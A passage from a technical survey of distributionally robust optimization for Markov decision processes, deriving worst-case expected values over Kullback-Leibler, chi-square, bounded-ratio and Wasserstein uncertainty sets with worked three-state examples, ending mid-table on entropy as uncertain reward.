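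min pᵀv = max over λ ≥ 0 and η of [ η − λρ − λ E φ*((η − v)/λ) ]

with the expectation taken under p̂. At λ = 0 the last term is 0 if η is at most every vᵢ and +∞ otherwise, so the expression reduces to min v.

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues derived this dual, with −η in place of η, in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2013). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann prove in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that the two sides are equal whenever ρ > 0 and φ is continuous at 1.

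The dual for norm balls includes a vector u, with one entry per state, to keep probabilities non-negative. Divergence balls don't need u because φ is infinite for negative ratios, so φ* already accounts for that constraint. The worst-case ratio in state i is the slope of φ* at (η − vᵢ)/λ, and this slope is never negative.

| Divergence | φ(t) for t ≥ 0 | φ*(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | eˢ − 1 |
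| Reversed Kullback-Leibler | −log t + t − 1 | −log(1 − s) for s < 1 |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | s + s²/4 for s ≥ −2, and −1 below |
| Bounded ratio | 0 up to 1/β, +∞ above | max(s, 0)/β |

### The Kullback-Leibler formula

For distributions, the first row gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ). With its conjugate, the dual objective is η − λρ − λE[e^((η−v)/λ) − 1]. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives E[e^((η−v)/λ)] = 1, so η = −λ log E[e^(−v/λ)]. Only λ remains:

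min pᵀv = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log E[e^(−v/λ)] − λρ ]

Ho and colleagues credit Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, with the first efficient algorithms for such sets in robust MDPs. Hu and Hong's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013) proved the formula for general distributions, including continuous ones.

In the three-state example, p̂ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = (10, 6, 2). At radius 0.05 the best λ is about 10.3. The expectation of e^(−v/λ) is 0.522, which makes the first term of the formula 6.70. Subtracting λρ = 0.51 gives a worst case of 6.19.

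The objective is concave in λ, so a one-dimensional search finds the maximum. The first term never exceeds p̂ᵀv, and the maximum is at least min v, so the best λ lies between 0 and (p̂ᵀv − min v)/ρ, which is 104 in the example. Halving that interval 27 times locates λ to within one millionth. An inaccurate λ still gives a lower bound; for instance, λ = 5 gives 5.90 and λ = 20 gives 5.95. Unlike the seminorm of a norm ball, the expectation depends on p̂, so the program needs a separate search for every state-action pair.

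A direct implementation can fail when the values are large compared with λ. If every value exceeds 1,000 and λ = 1, the computer rounds every e^(−v/λ) to zero, and the logarithm is undefined. Subtracting min v from all values before exponentiating and adding it back to the final result avoids this.

The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the worst-case expected value falls as the radius grows. At radius 0.05, an increase of 0.001 in the radius lowers that value by about 0.01.

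### Exponential reweighting and the Donsker-Varadhan formula

The slope of eˢ − 1 is eˢ, so the worst-case model multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

pᵢ = p̂ᵢ e^(−vᵢ/λ) / E[e^(−v/λ)]

In the example, the rescaled factors are 0.73, 1.07 and 1.58, which give the model (0.363, 0.321, 0.316). The total variation worst-case model moves probability only from the best state to the worst, whereas this one also raises the probability of the middle state, whose value of 6 is below the average. Two states with equal values always get the same factor, so ties between the best states do not produce several worst-case models. The worst-case model is unique for any λ > 0, so the worst-case value has no corner at such ties.

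The same reweighting appears in a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983. For any vector f, let p^f be the distribution proportional to p̂ᵢe^(fᵢ). Writing out the logarithms gives

D(p, p̂) = pᵀf − log E[e^f] + D(p, p^f)

The last term is never negative and is zero when p = p^f. If p has no zero entries, some f makes the term zero. Otherwise, we can choose f to make it as close to zero as we like. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is therefore the supremum of pᵀf − log E[e^f] over all f. Kuhn and colleagues derive this result from the conjugate in the table.

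Choosing f = −v/λ and rearranging gives a bound that holds for every distribution p:

pᵀv ≥ −λ log E[e^(−v/λ)] − λD(p, p̂)

Inside the ball, D(p, p̂) is at most ρ, so the right-hand side is at least the dual objective, which proves weak duality. Equality holds when p is the reweighted model and its divergence is exactly ρ, and the search chooses λ to meet this second condition.

The quantity −λ log E[e^(−v/λ)], with the expectation taken under p̂, is the minimum of pᵀv + λD(p, p̂) over all distributions p. An adversary may choose any model, but each unit of divergence from p̂ adds a penalty of λ to the expected value. Financial mathematicians call the corresponding measure for losses the entropic risk measure, and risk-sensitive control uses it with λ fixed in advance.

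Fixing λ and fixing the radius give different results when rewards change scale. At λ = 10.3 the example's score is 6.70, and doubling all values raises it only to 12.37. With a fixed radius, the best λ also doubles, so the worst-case value doubles exactly. The fixed-λ score fails the scaling condition, so it is not coherent in the sense of the section on support functions.

Without discounting, the entropic measure does not depend on how uncertainty unfolds over time. A prize of 1 with probability 0.25 scores 0.172 at λ = 1 whether one draw or two coin tosses decide it, whereas the two scores differed under contamination. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of the outcome, the entropic measure is the only relevant one with this property apart from the expectation.

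### Chi-square balls and the variance

The chi-square divergence is Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ. As long as (η − vᵢ)/λ ≥ −2 for every state, its conjugate is quadratic and the dual objective becomes

p̂ᵀv − λρ − E[(v − η)²]/(4λ)

The best η is the nominal expectation, which turns the expected square into V, the variance of v under p̂. The best λ is then ½√(V/ρ), and

min pᵀv = p̂ᵀv − √(ρV)

In the example V = 9.76. At radius 0.1 the penalty is √0.976 = 0.99, and the worst case is 6.21.

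The penalty depends on p̂, unlike the norm-ball penalty βκ_q(v), which is the same for every action with the same radius. The robust policy can therefore differ from the nominal one even when all actions have equal radii. Suppose a second action has the nominal model (0.25, 0.75, 0). Its nominal expectation is 7.0, below the first action's 7.2, but its variance is only 3. At radius 0.1 its worst case is 7 − √0.3 ≈ 6.45, which is higher than the first action's 6.21, so the robust policy chooses it.

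The worst-case ratios are tᵢ = 1 − (vᵢ − p̂ᵀv)√(ρ/V). The ratio of the best state reaches zero first, so the formula is exact if and only if

ρ ≤ V / (max v − p̂ᵀv)²

In the example, the limit is 9.76/2.8², or about 1.24. At larger radii, the worst-case distribution implied by the simple formula would assign a negative probability to the best state. At radius 2, the formula gives 2.78, but the true worst case is 3.01.

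For larger radii, Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, use a corrected form that they credit to Iyengar. It clips the values at a threshold α before computing the mean and the variance:

min pᵀv = max over α of [ E[min(v, α)] − √(ρ Var[min(v, α)]) ]

The reason is that the conjugate φ* is constant below s = −2. Any value above η + 2λ contributes to the dual as if it were exactly η + 2λ, so η + 2λ is the clipping threshold, and the clipped values use only the quadratic part of φ*. At radius 2 the best threshold is 7.17, and the worst-case model, (0, 0.254, 0.746), puts no probability on the best state. The best threshold usually lies between two of the states' values, whereas for total variation balls it could always be one of them.

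### Why small balls agree

The Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 and the chi-square ball of radius 0.1 gave nearly the same worst case, 6.19 and 6.21. Near t = 1 every smooth φ looks like a parabola once we remove any linear term, which has no effect on distributions. Its conjugate is then s + s²/(2φ″(1)) plus smaller terms, an expansion that *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses to find how the multiplier changes with the radius. Repeating the chi-square calculation with this parabola gives

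min pᵀv ≈ p̂ᵀv − √(2ρV/φ″(1))

The error is small compared with √ρ. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) obtains the same quadratic limit by rescaling the deviations from the nominal model. Since φ″(1) is 1 for Kullback-Leibler and 2 for chi-square, a Kullback-Leibler radius ρ corresponds to a chi-square radius 2ρ.

| Kullback-Leibler radius | Worst case | Chi-square radius | Worst case |
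|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6.88 | 0.01 | 6.89 |
| 0.05 | 6.19 | 0.1 | 6.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.98 | 1.0 | 4.08 |
| 1.61 | 2.00 | 3.22 | 2.34 |

The next term in the Kullback-Leibler expansion is ρκ₃/(3V), where κ₃ is the third central moment of v under p̂. In the example, κ₃ is −17.7, which is negative because the worst state lies far below the mean. At radius 0.05 the term is −0.03, which accounts for most of the gap between 6.19 and 6.21.

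The penalty for a small divergence ball grows with the square root of the radius, whereas for a norm ball it grows in proportion to the radius. Doubling a small divergence radius therefore raises the penalty by about 41%. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), so the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 lies inside the total variation ball of radius 0.158, whose worst case in the example is 5.94.

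The same second derivative determines the radius from data. For N independent trials with S possible results, Ben-Tal and colleagues use the fact that 2N·D/φ″(1) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom when N is large. A 95% confidence region then has radius

ρ = φ″(1) · χ²/(2N)

where χ² is the 95% quantile. With three states the quantile is 5.99, so 60 trials give 0.05 for Kullback-Leibler and 0.1 for chi-square, the radii of the example. With 500 possible next states, the quantile is about 552, and the same 60 trials would give a Kullback-Leibler radius of 4.6. The approximation is poor with so few trials per state, and a ball that large contains the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst state whenever that state's nominal probability is at least 1%.

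### Bounded ratios and conditional value at risk

An analyst may prefer to limit each ratio separately by requiring pᵢ ≤ p̂ᵢ/β for some β between 0 and 1. This corresponds to the last row of the table of conjugates. Since λφ*(s/λ) does not depend on λ there, the multiplier disappears, and the dual has the single variable η:

min pᵀv = max over η of [ η − E[max(η − v, 0)]/β ]

The worst-case expected value is the conditional value at risk at level β, the average over the worst fraction β of outcomes. The set is also an interval set with lower limits of zero, so the algorithm for interval sets finds the worst-case model. With β = 0.5, the upper limits for the three states are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the worst-case model is (0, 0.6, 0.4), and the worst half of outcomes averages 4.4.

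The dual gives 6 − (0.2 × 4)/0.5 = 4.4 at η = 6 and the same value at η = 10. Every η between 6 and 10 is optimal because the worst half ends exactly at the boundary between two states. In general, the best η is a β-quantile of v, which financial analysts call the value at risk.

If no ratio pᵢ/p̂ᵢ exceeds 1/β, then the average of log(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) under p is at most log(1/β). The Kullback-Leibler ball of radius log(1/β) therefore contains the whole bounded-ratio set, and the ball's worst-case expected value is at most the conditional value at risk. For β = 0.5, the radius is 0.69 and the ball's worst case is 3.44, compared with a conditional value at risk of 4.4.

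This is useful when an outcome must stay above a limit with probability at least 1 − β. If the conditional value at risk is above the limit, so are all but at most a fraction β of outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler value is lower still, so keeping it above the limit also satisfies the constraint. Hu and Hong showed that this requirement is equivalent to the Bernstein approximation, a standard conservative substitute for probability constraints.

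### Large radii and heavy tails

The distribution that puts all its probability on the worst state has Kullback-Leibler divergence log(1/p̂(worst state)). If the radius is at least this large, the ball contains that distribution and the worst-case value is min v. In the example the threshold is log 5, or about 1.61. Hu and Hong prove that the best λ is zero if and only if the radius is at least this large. If several states tie for worst, their total nominal probability replaces p̂(worst state). Since the formula divides by λ, a program should test this condition before searching for λ. For the chi-square divergence the threshold is 1/p̂(worst state) − 1, which is 4 in the example.

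With finitely many states, E[e^(−v/λ)] is finite for every λ > 0. With infinitely many outcomes it may be infinite for all λ, and Hu and Hong show that the worst-case expected loss is then infinite for every positive radius. Suppose a loss of at least L has nominal probability q. As long as ρ/log(1/q) is larger than q and below one, the adversary can raise the probability of such a loss to ρ/log(1/q) and stay inside the ball. This adds at least ρL/log(1/q) to the expected loss. If q falls exponentially, as in q = e^(−L), this amount is only ρ. If q = 1/L², a loss of at least one million has a nominal probability of one in a trillion, yet at radius 0.05 it can add about 1,800 to the expected loss, and larger losses can add more.

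Hu and Hong extend the result to total variation and several other distances, because balls in these distances contain small Kullback-Leibler balls. They suggest adding upper and lower limits on the ratios pᵢ/p̂ᵢ. With these limits, finding the worst case may require simulation.

### States that the nominal model excludes

If p̂ᵢ = 0 and pᵢ > 0, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that puts positive probability on a state the nominal model excludes. The same is true of chi-square balls and bounded ratios. Adding a fourth state worth −30 with nominal probability zero therefore leaves the worst case at 6.19.

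As with the forbidden transitions of the previous section, this is a mistake if the zero only reflects a small number of trials. Suppose an analyst has tried an action once and it led to the state worth 10. Then p̂ = (1, 0, 0) and the ball contains only p̂, so the robust value is 10 at every radius, and the action looks safe even though it has been tried only once.

With the arguments reversed, the divergence Σ p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ) is finite when p gives probability to unseen states but infinite when p excludes a state that has occurred. For N trials, the log-likelihood of a model p is lower than that of p̂ by exactly N times this divergence, so the ball contains all models under which the data are sufficiently likely. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used such likelihood sets in their 2013 work on robust MDPs.

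The dual needs one more condition when some states are unseen, meaning p̂ᵢ = 0. Each unit of probability on an unseen state adds c to the divergence, where c is the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. This limit is infinite for Kullback-Leibler and chi-square, and 1 for the reversed divergence. A unit of probability on an unseen state i therefore changes the Lagrangian by vᵢ + λc − η. If this is negative for some i, the Lagrangian is unbounded below, so the dual requires η − λc ≤ vᵢ for every unseen state.

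For the reversed divergence, let μ = η − λ. The best λ then has a closed form, which leaves one variable:

min pᵀv = max over μ ≤ min v of [ μ + e^(−ρ) · exp(E[log(v − μ)]) ]

Here min v includes the unseen states, but the expectation covers only states with positive nominal probability. The worst-case model divides each nominal probability by vᵢ − μ, rescales, and puts any remaining probability on the worst unseen state.

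With the original three states and radius 0.05, the best μ is −4.55 and the worst case is 6.16, close to the 6.19 for the ordinary divergence because φ″(1) = 1 for both. If the unseen state has value −30, μ can be at most −30, and the worst case falls to 5.26. The adversary puts 4.5% of the probability on the unseen state, where the most it could ever put is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. If the unseen state had value 0 instead, the best μ would still be −4.55. The adversary would not use that state, even though it is worse than the other three, because the same divergence lowers the expected value more when used to shift probability among those three.

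A program that sums only over observed states and omits the extra condition returns 6.16 regardless of the unseen state's value. That is the correct answer for the restricted set, which forbids probability on unseen states, and Kuhn and colleagues give a separate dual for each version. Wang and colleagues define the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the expectation under the nominal model. This would make the divergence zero or negative for every distribution, so the ball would contain every distribution. Their dual, however, is correct for the ordinary divergence, which takes the expectation under the adversary's model.

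The action tried once has N = 1, and with three states the radius formula gives 3.0, though the approximation behind it is meant for large N. The reversed ball then lets the adversary move up to 95% of the probability to the state worth 2, which lowers the action's robust value from 10 to 2.4.

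## Wasserstein balls and other distances between distributions

Divergence balls ignore the distance between states. A divergence compares the probabilities of each state under two models, so moving probability to a neighbouring state counts the same as moving it to the far end of the state space. The Wasserstein distance takes distance into account by weighting each unit of probability moved from state i to state j by the ground distance d(i,j). It is the smallest weighted total over all ways of turning one distribution into the other.

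### The distance and its dual

A transport plan Π lists the amount Πᵢⱼ of probability that moves from state i to state j. The entries of row i, including the amount that stays in place, add up to p̂ᵢ, and the entries of column j add up to pⱼ. The distance is then

W(p̂, p) = min over plans Π of Σ d(i,j) Πᵢⱼ

Suppose the three states of the example lie on a line, one unit apart, in the order of their values. Turning (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) means moving 0.1 of probability two units, at a transport cost of 0.2. If every two states were one unit apart, the cost would be the amount of probability moved, which is the total variation distance. Zhong and Ye show that weighted 1-norm balls are also transport balls, with wᵢ + wⱼ as the cost of moving a unit of probability from i to j.

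Over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, the inner minimisation is a linear program in the plan. The adversary chooses Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 to minimise Σ Πᵢⱼvⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = p̂ᵢ for every i and Σ d(i,j)Πᵢⱼ ≤ ρ. The model p needs no constraints of its own, because the column sums of such a plan always form a distribution. With multipliers αᵢ for the rows and λ ≥ 0 for the budget, the dual program maximises Σ p̂ᵢαᵢ − λρ subject to αᵢ ≤ vⱼ + λd(i,j) for all i and j. Since p̂ᵢ is never negative, the best αᵢ is the largest one allowed, so

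min pᵀv = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ p̂ᵢ · minⱼ (vⱼ + λd(i,j)) − λρ ]

Here λ is the penalty for moving one unit of probability by one unit of distance. For each nominal outcome i, the adversary either leaves it in place, at value vᵢ, or moves it to a worse state j and incurs a penalty of λd(i,j). As λ increases, outcomes move less far. At the optimal λ, the average distance moved can equal the radius.

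In the example, when the multiplier is below 4, the adversary moves all the probability to the last state, an average distance of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. When it is above 4, the adversary moves nothing. The radius 0.2 lies between 0 and 1.3, so the optimal multiplier is 4 and the dual value is 7.2 − 4 × 0.2 = 6.4. At this multiplier, several moves are equally good for the adversary, so there are several worst-case models, including (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

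If the reward depends on the next state, the same dual applies with the vector r(s,a,·) + γv in place of v, as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

### Nearby states and unseen states

If the three states are reordered on the line as 10, 2, 6, with their nominal probabilities unchanged, the best and worst states become neighbours. The worst cases for total variation at radius 0.1 and Kullback-Leibler at radius 0.05 remain 6.4 and 6.19. The Wasserstein worst case falls from 6.4 to 5.6, because the adversary can now move probability 0.2 directly from the best state to the worst, at a loss of 8 per unit of distance.

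Suppose the states are back in their original order, with the unseen state of the previous section added. That state is worth −30 and has nominal probability zero. If it lies one unit beyond the last state, the adversary moves probability 0.2 from the last state to it, and the worst case is 0.8. If it lies eight units beyond, each unit of probability moved there lowers the expected value by at most 4 per unit of distance, and the worst case is still 6.4. The Kullback-Leibler ball gives 6.19 wherever the state lies. An action tried once, with p̂ = (1, 0, 0) on the original three states, has a robust value of 9.2 in the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2, but 10 in every Kullback-Leibler ball.

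If the next state is continuous, such as a position measured to many decimals, no two trials give the same result. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies then contains the true distribution with probability zero. A Wasserstein ball contains both discrete and continuous distributions, and the analyst can choose its radius so that it includes the true one with a given confidence.

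That radius may have to be large, because for N samples of an m-dimensional state it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m) once m exceeds 2. Halving the radius in ten dimensions therefore takes 1,024 times as much data. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) reduce the amount of data needed by building a separate ball for each component of the state, when those components are independent. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the theoretical radius too conservative and recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation.

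### The Lipschitz penalty

In the example, the worst case was the nominal expectation minus the radius times 4, and 4 is the Lipschitz constant of v, the largest value of |vᵢ − vⱼ|/d(i,j). Write L for this constant. At the price λ = L no relocation pays, so every inner minimum in the dual equals vᵢ. Any λ gives a lower bound, and therefore

min pᵀv ≥ p̂ᵀv − ρL

The two sides are equal if the adversary can use the whole radius ρ to move probability between states where v falls at its steepest rate, L. Let Dᵢ be the distance from state i to the furthest state j with vᵢ − vⱼ = L·d(i,j), or zero if there is none. The shortcut is exact if and only if ρ ≤ Σ p̂ᵢDᵢ. In the example this limit is 1.3, and for any larger ρ all the probability is already in the last state.

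The limit can be zero. Suppose v = (10, 2, 2), so L = 8 because of the drop between the first two states. An action with nominal model (0, 0.5, 0.5) puts no probability on the first state, so its nominal expected value is 2. Its worst-case value is also 2 at every radius, because no state is worth less than 2, but at radius 0.2 the shortcut gives 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4.

The shortcut's error is harder to notice in a less extreme case. Take v = (10, 6, 2, −30) on a line of four states and an action with nominal model (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), whose nominal expectation is 8. The steepest step is the last one, so L = 32 and the shortcut gives 1.6. But the adversary can only use that step after moving probability from the second state to the third. Its best move shifts probability 0.1 from the second state to the last, and the true worst case is 4.4. The shortcut applies the steepest slope anywhere to every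 action, whereas the exact dual depends on p̂.

If v is linear and the space is unbounded, the shortcut is exact at every radius ρ, because the adversary can shift every outcome by ρ in the steepest direction.

Higher-order versions of the distance penalize long moves more heavily. The order-2 distance is the square root of the least average squared distance, so its dual has d² in place of d and ρ² in place of ρ. In the example, a radius of 0.2 limits the average squared distance to 0.04, and the worst case is 7.04. *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) prints the dual for general order without raising the radius to that power, which is correct only for order 1 and would give 6.4 in the example.

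### General theorems for continuous spaces

With infinitely many states, linear programming duality no longer proves the formula. It becomes

inf E_p[v] = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ E over x from p̂ of inf_y (v(y) + λd(x,y)) − λρ ]

Kuhn and colleagues credit the continuous case to several groups, whose conditions differ. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn centre the ball on N samples in a Euclidean space. Stated for values, their assumption is that v is the minimum of finitely many convex functions. The worst-case expected value is then the optimal value of a finite convex program. The program is linear if the functions are linear, the state space is a polytope and the ground distance is the 1-norm or the ∞-norm.

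Blanchet and Murthy (2019) allow any nominal distribution on any complete separable metric space, including all Euclidean spaces. They require v to be integrable under the nominal model and lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point never exceeds the lower limit of its values nearby. The transport cost must also be lower semicontinuous, and zero only between a point and itself. Gao and Kleywegt (2023) drop the semicontinuity condition on v for costs that are powers of a distance, and they characterise when a worst-case model exists.

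On unbounded spaces, a worst-case model may not exist. In an example of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, restated for values, all the nominal probability is at 0, and v is zero up to position 1 and falls with slope one after that. Moving probability 1/k to position ρk gives a model at distance exactly ρ from the nominal one and lowers the expected value by ρ − 1/k. As k grows, this reduction approaches ρ, but no model in the ball attains it. If v falls faster than linearly, for instance as −y², the same moves make the worst-case expected value −∞ at every positive radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, under their assumptions, a worst-case model exists if the state space is compact or v is convex.

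Some papers use the Wasserstein distance between distributions over models instead of distributions over states. In the distributionally robust MDPs that Grand-Clément describes, nature draws new transition probabilities at every step from a distribution that the adversary chooses, and only the mean of that distribution matters. If the ground distance between two models is a norm of their difference, moving the distribution by at most ρ shifts its mean by at most ρ in that norm. Away from the edge of the simplex, the adversary can produce every such shift by moving all models by the same vector. The possible means then form a norm ball around the original mean, and the earlier formulas apply.

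### Distances defined by test functions

The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem states that the order-1 Wasserstein distance between p and q is the largest value of pᵀf − qᵀf over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Replacing these functions with another class F gives a different distance, and distances of this form are called integral probability metrics.

All of them lead to the same kind of penalty. Assume that F is symmetric, so that −f belongs to F, up to a constant, whenever f does. Let c be the smallest number for which v = c·f + constant with some f in F; this is the size of v in the class. For every q in the ball,

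p̂ᵀv − qᵀv = c(p̂ᵀf − qᵀf) ≤ cρ

so the worst case is at least p̂ᵀv − ρc. For finitely many states and a closed convex class, the bound is exact if the adversary may use vectors with negative entries that still sum to one. This is the dual-norm rule again, with F as the unit ball of the dual norm. If all probabilities must be non-negative, the formula is a lower bound. It is exact for small enough radii when every nominal probability is positive, but with zeros in p̂ it may not be exact at any positive radius, as the cliff example showed.

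| Test functions | Distance | Size of v |
|---|---|---|
| Values between 0 and 1 | Total variation | Largest minus smallest value |
| q-norm at most 1 | p-norm | Span seminorm κ_q(v) |
| Lipschitz constant at most 1 | Wasserstein, order 1 | Lipschitz constant |
| Kernel norm at most 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy | Kernel norm, after subtracting the best constant |
| Linear in given features, weights of norm at most 1 | Feature distance of Zhou and colleagues | Norm of the weights without the bias |

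The maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel, a similarity score between states, such as 0.5^|i − j| for states on a line. If the matrix of scores K is positive definite, the distance between p and q is √((p − q)ᵀK(p − q)), and the kernel norm of a function f is √(fᵀK⁻¹f). If K is the identity matrix, the ball is the 2-norm ball and the size of v is κ₂(v). Positive scores between neighbours make the norm larger for functions that jump between them. With the kernel above, the example's v = (10, 6, 2) has size 6.53, and the rearranged v = (10, 2, 6) has size 8.26. At radius 0.2 the worst cases are 5.89 and 5.55, whereas the 2-norm ball gives 6.07 for both.

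If no state's similarity to itself exceeds 1, the expected discrepancy between N observed outcomes and the true distribution is at most 1/√N in any dimension, so the radius shrinks much faster than in a Wasserstein ball. But v has to be smooth in the sense of the kernel. On a continuous space, a value function with a jump has infinite norm under the usual smooth kernels, so the penalty is infinite, even though the true worst case can never fall below the lowest value of v.

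### The linear-feature penalty

Zhou and colleagues designed their distance for problems with too many states to list. They approximate the value function by v(s) = ψ(s)ᵀw, where ψ(s) is a short vector of features whose first entry is always 1. The weight on that entry is the bias. The test functions are ψ(s)ᵀξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ 1. If a deviation u from p̂ sums to zero, it changes the expected value by yᵀw, where y = Ψᵀu collects the changes in the expected features, Ψ is the matrix of all feature vectors, and y₁ = 0. When the columns of Ψ are linearly independent, every y with y₁ = 0 is possible, and the radius δ limits the dual norm of the remaining entries. Hence

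min pᵀv = p̂ᵀv − δ‖w₂,…,w_d‖

Here the minimum allows negative probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues justify for small δ and strictly positive p̂. If p̂ has zeros, the formula is generally only a lower bound. In practice, the formula is useful because the simulator doesn't have to produce a worst-case model. If it draws a single next state s′, then r + γv(s′) − γδ‖w₂,…,w_d‖ is an unbiased estimate of the robust update.

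They used the penalty in an actor-critic method, in which one component learns values and another improves the policy. They tested the resulting policy on a simulated robot navigation task with strong one-sided steering noise that was absent in training. It always reached the target, while a policy from standard training never did.

The formula cannot explain this gain in the linear case because, as with the simple norm formulas, an equal penalty for every state and action leaves the policy unchanged unless the problem has terminal states. The gain may come from the neural networks that replaced the linear features in the experiments, or from the fact that the robot's episodes end. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) uses the same penalty for problems with limits on expected costs. In those problems, a constant shift matters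 even in the linear case because it affects whether a policy's worst-case cost stays under the limit.

### What the computation costs

With finitely many states, vⱼ + λd(i,j) is a straight line in λ for each pair i and j. The minimum over j is therefore concave and piecewise linear in λ. It depends only on v and the distances, so Zhong and Ye compute it for all i once per sweep, in about S² log S steps for S states. Each state-action pair then takes about S log S steps to find the best λ and a worst-case model. These counts underlie their strongly polynomial bound for Wasserstein sets. For 500 states and 10 actions, ignoring constant factors, a sweep takes about 25 million steps, compared with 2.5 million for an ordinary sweep.

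On a continuous space, the infimum over y is the difficult part. If v is a neural network, each sampled outcome x requires minimizing a non-convex function over y. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier method that looks for the worst state within a fixed distance of each sample, but it has a guarantee only for finite state spaces.

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) starts from the dual and reduces each step of a finite-horizon problem to a maximisation over the dual variable λ. It then computes how the robust value changes with the policy without differentiating the worst-case model. This is the slope argument from the section on support functions, and the derivatives are one-sided because several models may tie for worst.

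*Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), which studies market making, replaces the Wasserstein distance by the Sinkhorn distance. This distance adds to the transport cost ε times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the plan from a reference plan. If the reference sends every outcome to a state drawn from a fixed distribution ν, the entropic formula of the previous section turns each inner minimum into

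−λε log Σⱼ νⱼ exp(−(vⱼ + λd(i,j))/(λε))

An average over draws from ν thus replaces a search. With ε = 0.1 and uniform ν, the example's worst case at radius 0.2 is about 6.7 instead of 6.4, because the divergence uses up part of the radius. If the radius is too small, the ball is empty.

Even an exact inner minimum does not guarantee convergence when the program stores v as a combination of features. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that each sweep then applies the robust update and fits the features to the result. The update shrinks the largest gap between two value functions, but the fit controls the mean-square gap, so the combination can diverge. Convergence is known to hold if no model in the set gives any state more than 1/γ times its nominal probability, with a strict margin. At γ = 0.9, the example's Wasserstein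 ball meets this condition only for radii below about 0.022. A ball never meets it if any of its models gives positive probability to a state whose nominal probability is zero.

Li and colleagues avoid the condition by changing the uncertainty set. Their adversary chooses a mixture of finitely many simulators, such as inventory models with low, normal and peak demand. Their method finds a policy within ε of optimal using a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε². It does not apply to a Wasserstein ball on a continuous space, because such a ball is not the set of mixtures of any finite list of models.

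## Budgets shared between actions or states, and robustness as regularisation

The sets in the previous sections are (s,a)-rectangular, so the adversary can use the full radius against every action at once. A less pessimistic alternative is to set one budget for all actions in a state, or one for the whole model. The adversary must then divide the budget, and the best division depends on which actions the policy plays. The penalty for uncertainty therefore becomes a penalty on the policy, called a regulariser in reinforcement learning. The simplest case has known transitions and uncertain rewards.

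### Uncertain rewards

For a state s, let π_s be the vector of probabilities with which the policy plays each action, and let d be the vector of errors in the rewards, with one entry per action. The adversary picks d from a set R_s to minimise π_sᵀd. This is the familiar inner minimisation with the policy in place of the value function, so the answer is again a support function:

min over d in R_s of π_sᵀd = −σ_{R_s}(−π_s)

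Derman and colleagues conclude that the robust value of a policy solves the ordinary Bellman equation with σ_{R_s}(−π_s) subtracted in every state. This penalty does not depend on v, so the update remains a γ-contraction, and policy iteration converges as fast as on an ordinary MDP.

If each action has its own interval of reward errors, from −α(a) to α(a), the support function is Σ α(a)π(a|s). It is linear in the policy and has the same effect as lowering each reward by α(a), as in the first section. If the actions instead share a budget, with R_s a 2-norm ball of radius α_s, the penalty is α_s‖π_s‖₂. The norm is 1 for a policy that always plays the same action, about 0.71 for one that plays two actions equally often, and 1/√A for one that plays A actions equally often. In the worst case, the adversary lowers the reward of action a by α_s·π(a|s)/‖π_s‖₂, in proportion to how often the policy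 plays it, so the adversary has to split its budget when the policy mixes actions.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value, can use the same deviation. By the slope argument from the section on support functions, they can hold the worst-case rewards fixed while differentiating. The robust gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient with the reward of each action lowered by α_s·π(a|s)/‖π_s‖₂, and samples from the nominal model are enough to estimate it. Derman and colleagues did not extend this result to uncertain transitions, because there the penalty also depends on the value function.

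### Entropy as an uncertain reward

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which rewards the policy for trying different actions. Derman and colleagues asked which reward errors would produce this bonus and two related penalties. In each case, they let the error for each action take any value at or above a lower limit, and the adversary always picks that limit.

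| Penalty | Lowest reward error for action a |
|---|---|
| Negative entropy, Σ π ln π | ln(1/π(a\|s)) |
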